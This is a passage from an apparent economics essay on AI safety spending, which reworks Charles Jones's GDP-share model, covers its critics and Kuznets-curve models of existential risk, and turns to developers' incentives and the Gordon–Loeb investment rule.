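Combining the evidence is difficult too. Three independent tests that each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time will all miss it 0.1% of the time, but if they share the same flaw, all three could miss it 10% of the time. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share flaws, so a large volume of their research may contain much less independent evidence than it appears to. The agents' convergence on methods in Anthropic's experiments makes this concern more credible, although agents that agree on methods don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

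Anthropic replies that agents that handle the measurable problems free human researchers for the vaguer ones, and that better methods for learning from a weak supervisor could eventually help train agents on tasks that people can't grade reliably. The first reply seems right but limited. The second depends on methods carrying over to new settings, and the one attempt to move an April method to a production model failed. Bowkis and colleagues also see training on easier tasks as one of the two leading options, but point out that nobody could directly check whether it had worked on the hard ones.

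The objection limits how much cheap agents are worth to a developer. In the example with a 1% risk of losing $10 trillion, suppose half of the risk comes from failures that benchmarks can measure and half from failures they can't. Agents that eliminated the measurable half would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, far more than they cost. The other $50 billion of expected loss would remain however many agent-hours the developer bought, even though its benchmark scores would be close to perfect.

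## Jones's estimate of what society should spend

Economists can ask how much people would pay to reduce the remaining risk even if benchmarks can't measure it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, took the development of advanced AI as given and asked what share of national income should go toward preventing it from killing everyone. His March 2025 draft usually recommended several percent of GDP a year, far more than anyone spends. But the draft appears to mix annual and ten-year figures. Using consistent units removes most of the recommended spending unless the risk is higher than Jones assumed.

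### The value of a statistical life

Jones begins by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives the comparison little weight, because there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he estimated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of the population.

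His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from behavior, such as what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. United States agencies use about $10 million when they assess safety rules.

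At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is nearly 6% of GDP per head a year. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### The spending rule

Jones's model has one representative person, who has income y for a period of T years and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x). If they survive, they enjoy a future worth V. The person maximizes

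u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, that consumption brings, and β discounts the future. Spending slightly more on safety costs u′(c), the utility the money would have brought as consumption. It gains −δ′(x)·β·V, the fall in the probability of extinction times the discounted value of the future. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

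Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c turns this into a rule about shares of income:

s/(1 − s) = η·δ·v

Jones estimates the share of income society should spend on safety by multiplying the elasticity of risk, the remaining risk, and the discounted value of future life divided by consumption. He first uses deliberately low values, with an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). With these values, society would spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

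For a full solution he needs a return curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·exp(−α·x)

This is the exponential curve from the worked example with a floor, because spending can remove only a proportion φ of the initial risk δ0. The parameter α is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, δ0 is 1%, φ is one half, and any catastrophe happens after ten years. To set α, Jones assumes that if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety, half of the removable risk would disappear, cutting the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.

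### Results in the March 2025 draft

With these numbers, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

Since nobody knows the right numbers, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and hard to reduce. Allowing the initial risk to be as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

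In the draft, the best share of GDP to spend on safety rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if that would remove half, and 12.5% if that would remove 80%. The share falls because, as in the worked example, a moderate budget removes most of the removable risk once safety work is very effective (87% in the last case).

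### A mismatch in the units

With GDP per person at $85,000, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, so the program costs about four times what it is worth. It also costs more than the $100,000 that Jones estimates people would pay to eliminate the entire 1% risk.

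By our calculation, the discrepancy comes from the units used for the value of life. A footnote in the draft sets one year's GDP equal to x = 1/T. With T at ten years, an income of 1 means ten years' GDP. But the formula sets the value of life at 180 times income, and the 180 is measured in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, it should be 18. The draft's shortcut formula has the same problem. It starts with a willingness to pay of 60% of one year's GDP, subtracts 20% to allow for the effectiveness of spending, and treats the remaining 40% as the share to spend in each of ten years.

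Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar returns more than a dollar. After Jones discounts the future and allows for the ten years of life people will have lived before the risk arrives, the first dollar returns $4.23 in the draft's units. It returns only 42 cents when the units are made consistent, so optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Treating income as one year's GDP throughout gives the same 42 cents, because α then falls by a factor of ten.

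The table gives the best annual spending as a share of GDP, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Jones's draft | Consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
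| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0% |
| Catastrophe after 5 years | 16.9% | 0% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

Large spending could still be right after the correction, but with a ten-year period, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The first dollar breaks even at an initial risk of about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 2.7% at a risk of 3%, 8.3% at 5%, and 15.8% at 10%.

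Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. His conclusion holds for anyone who expects a risk of that size within a decade. But a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1% per decade, which is below the break-even point.

We also estimated the simulation results by integrating numerically over Jones's ranges. With his units, this roughly reproduces his results. With consistent units, the best level of spending is zero in about 85% of cases instead of 33%, and the average falls from 8.1% to about 0.5% of GDP. That would still be around $150 billion a year for the United States.

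No assumption about how effective spending is can restore the original baseline figure. Removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years. The Gordon–Loeb limit caps optimal spending at 37% of that value, or about 2.2% of GDP a year. The exact maximum in this model is just over 2%, which is optimal when spending a year's GDP would remove about 99% of the removable risk.

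### Later versions and Lashkari's discussion

The mismatch was already in the January 2025 draft, where Jones used the same calibration and also reported 15.8%. Jones kept the calibration and the simulation results in slides from August 2025. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones (2025) still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) repeated the 8% average and put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

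More recently, Jones has emphasized a smaller sum, $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of GDP, which he called easy to justify in his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Over ten years, that would cost about $2,900 per American, so it would have to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to pay for itself. In his baseline, it would cut the risk by only 0.011 points. The sum is easy to justify if safety spending is about three times as effective as he assumed, or if the risk is about three times as high.

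Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York came close to identifying the units problem in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* He rewrote the spending rule in dollars, with spending per person equal to the elasticity times the risk times $10 million. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, that is $1,000. He marked this step with question marks and compared the result with Jones's baseline of 16% of $86,000, or about $13,800.

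Lashkari did not identify an error in the units. Much of the gap comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 in the baseline. With that elasticity and the remaining risk of 0.67%, his formula gives about $18,000 for the whole program, whereas Jones's baseline spends $13,800 every year for ten years.

Lashkari also asked what the money would buy. Covid measures had fairly clear costs, whereas many proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how quickly companies develop AI. Jones's model has safety spending separate from development, so it leaves out any benefits lost to a slowdown. For comparison, Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1% of United States GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%.

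### Extinction and the price of one life

Jones assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Judith Chevalier questioned this in her comment on his paper. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about everyday risks, and nobody has shown that people would pay in proportion to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looked at what the United States has paid to prevent asteroid impacts.

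She roughly estimates that spending about $3 billion lowered the probability of an asteroid wiping out the country's population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at about $0.75 million each. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million because the model accounts for the ten years that pass before the catastrophe.

A low price per life doesn't by itself show that people place little value on preventing extinction. A country that finds a cheap way to deflect asteroids will pay little for each life saved, however much it values them. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming constant returns, which means the country could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. If the first few billion dollars bought most of the available protection, the inference fails. She also considers it possible that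 people want the protection but misjudge small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defense by NASA.

Measuring the loss by the value of life also leaves out some of the harms people fear from AI. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of political power, which need not cause deaths. Including such harms would raise the estimated loss, but a model of deaths has no way to value them in money.

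### Future generations

In his baseline, Jones gives future people no weight. To include them, he adds the value of their lives to V. In the variation shown in the table, he counts a future population as large as the present one and values each future person's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best share in his draft from 15.8% to 29.5%.

In consistent units, adding concern for future people raises the share that society should spend from zero to 4.9%, using the weight that reproduces Jones's 29.5%. Jones describes the change as equivalent to tripling the value of future life, and an exact tripling would give 2.7%. If the risk is 1% and spending is as effective as Jones assumes, his argument therefore needs some concern for future people to justify any spending, although he presents it as working without any.

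A different cost-benefit calculation does work without them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley considered a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assumed it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

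If such an event would kill at least five in nine people, the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, for a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assumed that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

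The case for AI safety in particular is less direct, because AI research and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the money goes to pandemic prevention, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. But on the same assumptions, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, a condition much easier to meet than the one Jones's baseline does not satisfy.

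Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments shouldn't count the full value of future generations when deciding how much to spend. If the loss of all possible future people counts as overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. Governments would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for measures such as permanently isolated underground colonies. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with extra spending on future people only up to the amount the public is willing to pay.

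A much richer future also raises the amount society should be willing to spend, even if people discount that future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, assumes in its baseline that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even with the low probabilities it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this is what society should be willing to pay to remove the risk with certainty, so it can't be compared directly with Jones's optimal level of spending.

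### Guesses about effectiveness

Jones had no data on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. His baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and his simulations allow anything from nothing to 99%. The wide range shows how much the answer depends on effectiveness, but the average across the simulations depends on the limits he chose. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment. They defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them.

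The assumptions become easier to compare as the cost of lowering the risk by one basis point.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| NunoSempere, past safety work | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumption | $40 billion |
| Jones, first basis point in the baseline | About $900 billion |

If extinction would kill 340 million Americans and each life is worth $10 million, preventing one basis point of risk is worth $340 billion to the United States. Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions about lives and discounting would lower the benefit to about $65 billion. NunoSempere's whole range is far below $340 billion, and Jones's baseline is far above it. The estimates cover somewhat different risks, but that doesn't explain why Jones's baseline is about 700 times the top of NunoSempere's range.

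Jones's assumption may well be too pessimistic about the first dollars spent. A year of United States GDP is about $31 trillion, and safety research has never had a budget near that. If the first few billion dollars go to the best projects, they could remove much more risk than a curve calibrated on trillions implies. Jones's exponential curve ties the return on the first dollar to the return on the trillionth, so it can't combine a high return on the first with a low return on the trillionth.

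If spending were a thousand times as effective as in Jones's baseline, the best budget, calculated in consistent units, would be about 0.09% of GDP, or $27 billion a year. This is much smaller than any positive share in the table but much better justified, because the first dollar would return more than $400.

Safety spending could also increase risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about Jones's paper, asked what risk reduction per dollar he had assumed. The commenter also worried about the net effect of suddenly spending $100 billion a year, because many people trying to reduce AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. In Jones's function, however, risk can only fall as spending (x) rises.

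### From the nation to one developer

Chevalier points out that Jones doesn't specify who would spend the money. No developer could do it alone, since one percent of GDP is nearly ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. It would amount to about $280 million for each of the 1,100 people counted in the safety field in September 2025. Most of it would have to go to something other than today's kind of research, such as security, large experiments or the income lost when companies delay a model.

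A share of national GDP can't be converted into a share of one company's revenue. Jones's 1% is the risk from all advanced AI, including misuse by people outside the companies. A small developer with a dangerous model may contribute far more to that risk than a larger one with weak models. Society gets the largest reduction in risk for its money when the last dollar spent at each developer removes the same amount of risk, which can require very different budgets for companies of the same size.

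The value of the loss does apply to a single developer's spending. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so a $100 million safety project is worth it to the country if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 3 in 100 million. But nobody can measure a change that small, and a developer deciding in its own interest would require a much larger reduction.

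A loss this large doesn't necessarily require a huge budget. On the exponential curve, increasing the loss in the worked example from $10 trillion to $3.4 quadrillion raises the best level of spending only from $7.8 billion to $19.5 billion.

A government also cannot find the national optimum by adding up what each developer would need to spend if it worked alone. A method that one company publishes can make every company's models safer, while a company that guards its model weights or monitors its users mostly reduces the risk from its own systems. Jones has suggested taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety. A government could use that money to pay once for research that all developers need, and leave each developer to pay for protecting its own models.

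## Whether safety spending rises with wealth

Jones asks how much of a fixed income a society should spend on safety. But incomes usually grow, and people tend to protect their lives more carefully as they get richer. A society that spends too little on AI safety today might therefore correct this as it grows, and economists have worked out the conditions under which it would. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a developer with growing revenue, because its owners value the next dollar of profit about as much as the previous one.

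### From pollution to catastrophe

The idea comes from research on pollution. In 1998 the economist Nancy Stokey modeled a society that can consume more if it accepts more pollution. While the society is poor, pollution rises with the economy. Once it is rich enough, it gives up some consumption for cleaner production, and pollution falls. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar one for inequality. In Stokey's model it appears only if extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer.

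Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applied the idea to disasters that could end civilization. The existential risk Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that the risk of such disasters first rises with economic growth and then falls as richer societies buy more safety. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) wrote the hazard rate, the probability per year of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, as

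δ = k·C^ε·H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is the total amount of safety goods, such as pollution control and laboratory protection, and k is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by ε%, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by β%.

If safety always gets the same share of society's resources, C and H grow together, and doubling both multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect. When it is negative, risk falls even if that share never rises. When it is 0.2, each doubling of the economy raises the hazard by 15%, so risk can fall only if a growing share of resources goes to safety.

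Growing wealth can supply that share. A rich person gets less out of an extra dollar than a poor person does, and has a more comfortable life to lose. The parameter γ is the percentage by which the benefit of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. The table shows what a year of life is worth, in years of consumption, for three values of γ. At a consumption level of 1, life is barely worth living.

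| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 99 |

If γ is 2, a person ten times richer will give up about ten times as large a share of consumption for the same gain in survival. If γ is 0.5, a year of life is never worth more than two years of consumption, however rich people get. In Aschenbrenner's model, this wealth effect doesn't depend on how much people care about the distant future.

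### A hazard that rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model in a simpler form. A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the proportion of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

δ = k·A^α·x^β

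The exponent β now measures how much the hazard falls when people consume less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it is above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns. The exponent α is positive, so new technology always adds danger if policy stays the same. An imaginary planner who acts for everyone chooses x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.01% a year, α is 1, and β and γ are both 2. Suppose also that the future of civilization is worth 50 years of the best possible life. (In the full model this value rises over time, but keeping it fixed makes the arithmetic easier.)

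When A is 5, the welfare lost by giving up 1% of consumption is four times the value of the added safety, so the planner spends nothing on safety. When A is 10, the loss and the benefit are equal. When A is 20, the safety gained by giving up the first 1% of consumption is worth four times the welfare lost.

| Technology (A) | Share given up for safety | Consumption | Hazard per year | Hazard with no safety spending |
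|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 37% | 12.6 | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| 40 | 60% | 15.9 | 0.06% | 0.40% |
| 80 | 75% | 20 | 0.05% | 0.80% |

The hazard doubles each time technology (A) doubles until A reaches 10, and then falls by 21% with each further doubling. People still get richer after that point, but much more slowly than technology would allow. The sacrifices are far larger than the few percent of GDP in Jones's draft, because this planner has to offset a danger that never stops growing.

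The sudden switch from no safety spending to a lot of it is unrealistic, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a small change to the hazard function removes it without affecting the long run. In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and civilization has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. They chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation isn't a forecast.

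### When the risk never falls far enough

Civilization has a chance of lasting only if the hazard falls fast enough for the total risk over all future years to stay finite. In the 2024 model this requires γ to be above 1. The hazard then eventually falls each year by

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

times the growth rate of technology, which is 0.4% a year in the simulation. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Macroeconomists usually estimate γ at between 1 and 2, so the condition probably holds, although these estimates come from ordinary choices about work and saving.

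In the model, β must also be larger than α. Otherwise, the hazard would not fall even if people held their consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety. They could survive only by letting consumption shrink toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

Aschenbrenner's earlier model has a similar limit, which depends on the returns to research. Suppose that population grows at a rate n and that consumption per person stays constant, so total consumption also grows at n. If nearly all workers and scientists move to safety, total safety goods grow at n + g, where g is the growth in output per worker that comes from research. The hazard then falls only if

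ε·n < β·(n + g)

With n at 1% and g at 2%, consumption can be up to three times as potent in creating risk as safety goods are in reducing it before a catastrophe becomes inevitable in the long run. If new ideas are harder to find and g is only 0.5%, the limit drops to 1.5 times. Above the limit, the scale effect is too strong for research to overcome.

### Faster growth and total risk

If risk comes from technology that already exists, faster growth can make civilization safer. In the numerical example, suppose technology has just reached a level of 10. If growth is 2% a year, the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs from then on is 14%. At 4% it is 7%, because society spends half as long at each dangerous level. If growth stops, the chance of a catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, which adds up to 63% over a thousand years and approaches certainty over longer periods.

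Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people who expect faster growth have a better future to protect, so they accept more safety measures now. But the benefit of faster growth may be small. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends on the kind of risk. A state risk comes from being in a situation, such as having nuclear arsenals, and accumulates as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a more capable AI model. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom. Faster growth shortens exposure to state risks, but it may only make transition risks come sooner.

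How faster development affects transition risk depends on whether doing several risky things at once is worse than doing them one after another. Suppose doubling the pace of development multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. The same developments then take half as long, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Total risk stays the same if ζ is 1, as in Jones's models of risky technology, and doubles if ζ is 2.

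Policy can reduce this effect. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, once a society has started making sacrifices, a brief speed-up raises total risk only if ζ is above 5. This result assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Testing wastewater for new pathogens does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

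Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) used these trade-offs to ask which rate of growth minimizes the total probability of catastrophe. Their December 2025 version describes two ways growth can reduce risk if some dangerous technology already exists. Growth brings technological solutions sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

Adding a hypothetical transition risk with a ζ of 2 to the example shows how such a rate arises. At 2% growth, this risk contributes 0.024 to cumulative risk (the sum of the hazard over time), and its contribution is proportional to the growth rate. The state risk contributes 0.15 at 2% growth, an amount that falls in inverse proportion to the growth rate.

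| Growth of technology per year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 27% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% |

The safest growth rate here is 5%. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. According to a passage from the December version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite if transition risk rises steeply with the pace of experiments, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. The rate "may easily be high", according to the abstract. Whether it is depends on how large the two kinds of risk are, and nobody has measured either for AI.

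All of this concerns growth in technology as a whole, and speeding up only one part of it can have the opposite effect. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety improves over time regardless of how fast other technology advances. Accelerating the other technology can then make catastrophe certain when humanity might otherwise have survived. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post that announced the first draft, raised a similar worry about AI. The commenter cited an argument by Wei Dai that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up.

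Timing is another problem for AI. Another commenter on the post pointed out that the long-term benefits of growth will never arrive if advanced AI causes a catastrophe in the next 50 to 100 years. In the 2024 simulation, society doesn't start paying for safety until about 25 years from now.

### Consumption or technology as the source of risk

The philosopher David Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument that humanity is in a brief "time of perils", but he doesn't find it convincing. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out three objections from Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. First, in Aschenbrenner's original model, consumption drives the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, not with how much they consume. Second, it is unclear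 whether having more people work on safety would be enough. Third, real governments may not follow the best policy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model answers Thorstad's criticism. In the model, the hazard rate rises directly with technology, but risk still eventually falls. This answers the first objection, but the model only keeps risk under control by assuming that people can always offset new technology by consuming a smaller share of what it makes possible. That assumption holds for a dangerous product that a government can ban. It may not hold for an AI model that anyone can download, because people can't withdraw a technology that has already spread, even if they become richer.

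Safety technology can also create dangers. Harris gives the example of asteroid-deflection technology, which could increase the risk of an impact if people also used it for mining or military operations. In the hazard function, such side effects would lower β. If they pushed β below α, the risk would never start to fall.

### One planner or many governments

Carl Shulman, who later wrote the cost-benefit study with Thornley, objected that Aschenbrenner's model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, which he thought left out nearly all of the problem. In a comment quoted under leopold's post, he wrote that such a world would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19 at the start. Real countries compete with each other and get only a small part of the benefit from the risks they reduce.

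Suppose that the world in the numerical example consists of 25 equal countries, each caring only about its own people. A country that gives up 1% of its consumption then reduces the world's hazard by only a twenty-fifth as much as if every country did the same. The countries therefore start spending on safety when technology reaches 50 instead of 10, which is 80 years later at 2% growth. The hazard still eventually falls, but it peaks at 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%.

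Rivalry between countries could prevent safety spending from rising with wealth. Shulman points out that a country may accept a risk of global catastrophe because it fears being conquered, however rich its people are. Richer people have more to lose from both conquest and extinction, so becoming richer doesn't clearly make them choose safety over military strength.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results depend on good policy. They claim only that growth speeds up future safety efforts to the extent that governments do, or eventually will, weigh consumption against safety properly. If governments don't, faster growth may reduce risk less, or even increase it. They also think that slowing growth would reduce risk only if policy failed severely and lastingly. The 25-country example suggests that such a failure can happen even when each government does what is best for its own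 people.

### Risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a greater risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it, because people value future consumption less when they might not live to enjoy it. Parents can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children who will benefit later, but extinction would kill the children too. If M is the yearly probability of extinction, a benefit t years away is worth (1 − M)^t of its full value. A benefit 30 years away therefore keeps 97% of its value if M is 0.1%, but only 21% if M is 5%.

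A low expected chance of survival could weaken the wealth effect, since richer people may see little point in protecting a future they don't expect to have. The planner in the Kuznets models already accounts for this, because the value of civilization includes the chance that it survives. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what a safety measure does.

Suppose that people discount the future by 2% a year for reasons other than the hazard, that the hazard stays constant, and that each year of life is equally good. As Growiec and Prettner's argument would suggest, a measure that removes 0.1 percentage points of risk for one year is worth less when the hazard is higher, falling from 17 days of life at a hazard of 0.1% to 5 days at 5%. But if the measure instead removes a tenth of the year's risk, its value rises from 2 days at the lower hazard to 26 at the higher one,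 so greater danger makes prevention more attractive.

If people didn't discount the future for any other reason, the measure that removes a tenth of the risk would be worth the same at both levels. Thorstad similarly finds that if all centuries are equally valuable, cutting one century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Growiec and Prettner's paradox is therefore strongest for safety research that takes decades to produce results, and weak for measures that reduce a large risk right away.

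### From a planner to a developer

The wealth effect works because people value extra consumption less as they get richer, but a company's profits don't lose value in the same way. A large company's owners are mostly investors with money in many companies, and an extra $1 billion of profit changes each one's standard of living very little. They therefore want the company to value its hundredth billion as much as its first.

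Take a developer that earns a constant profit of R a year, discounts future profit at a rate r, and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. The company is worth R/(r + δ), where δ is again the hazard rate. If β is 2, giving up 1% of a year's profit cuts that year's hazard by 2%. Safety spending is then worthwhile if

0.02·δ·R/(r + δ) > 0.01·R

R cancels from both sides, leaving δ > r. A developer with a discount rate of 10% would therefore spend nothing on safety until the hazard exceeds 10% a year, whether it earns $1 billion or $100 billion. The planner in the earlier example started spending at 0.1%. The developer's threshold is higher because the developer counts only its own profits. Growing richer doesn't lower the threshold, because the owners still value each dollar of profit just as much.

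This developer's safety budget could still rise as a share of its profits. If its technology became more dangerous every year, it would have to spend more just to keep the hazard at 10%. A growing safety share is therefore not evidence of a wealth effect, and it doesn't mean the risk is falling.

The calculation assumes that a given cut in the hazard always costs the same percentage of profit. If $1 billion instead buys the same protection for a developer of any size, a larger developer will spend more because it has more to lose. This effect is separate from the falling marginal value of money.

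Safety spending may rise with wealth in some cases. A young company that struggles to raise money may value its next dollar at much more than a dollar, so it may start spending on safety only once it has enough cash. This effect happens once and ends when the company can raise money easily. Founders who care about safety for its own sake may also spend more on it as their company grows. But growth was not enough at OpenAI, where executives turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips while the company's total compute was growing.

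Society's wealth can still affect a developer through the law. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe growth as reducing risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. For AI developers, the Kuznets curve is therefore better understood as a theory of what voters will demand than of company budgets. In the table of life values, when consumption rises from 5 to 10 and γ is 2, the monetary value of a year of life rises 4.5-fold. A government that charged developers for the risk they create should raise the charge by the same factor. On the exponential curve in the opening worked example, a 4.5-fold increase in the loss raises the best safety budget from $7.8 billion to $10.8 billion.

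Growth can also make it easier for a developer to spend more on safety, but the developer still needs a reason to do so. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute, which quadruples every year, among customers, capability research and safety research. If the developer postpones capability research for a year, it can follow its original research schedule a year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers.

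Without regulation, the developer in this scenario keeps 5% of its compute for safety, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If a rule requires it to do safety research first and then put all its spare compute into safety, the chance falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the rule to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from its services over five years. These numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The developer has the same growing supply of compute in both cases, so the lower risk comes from the rule.

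## The safety that customers pay for

Even when no rule requires it, a developer has a reason to spend on safety if failures cost it money. If a chatbot insults people or gives them bad legal advice, or a hacker steals their records, the companies that use the model lose business and will pay less for it. Economists studying computer security, where firms buy protection mainly to avoid their own losses, worked out how much a self-interested firm should spend on such problems.

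### The 37% rule

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. A breach would cost the firm a fixed sum. The firm can't change how likely an attack is, but it can spend to lower the information's vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds), with diminishing returns.

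In one of the two families of return curves they studied, risk falls exponentially with spending, as in the opening worked example. The best spending there is x* = ln(a·d0·L)/a, and the loss that the firm would expect if it spent nothing is d0·L. Dividing one by the other, and writing y for a·d0·L, gives

x*/(d0·L) = ln(y)/y

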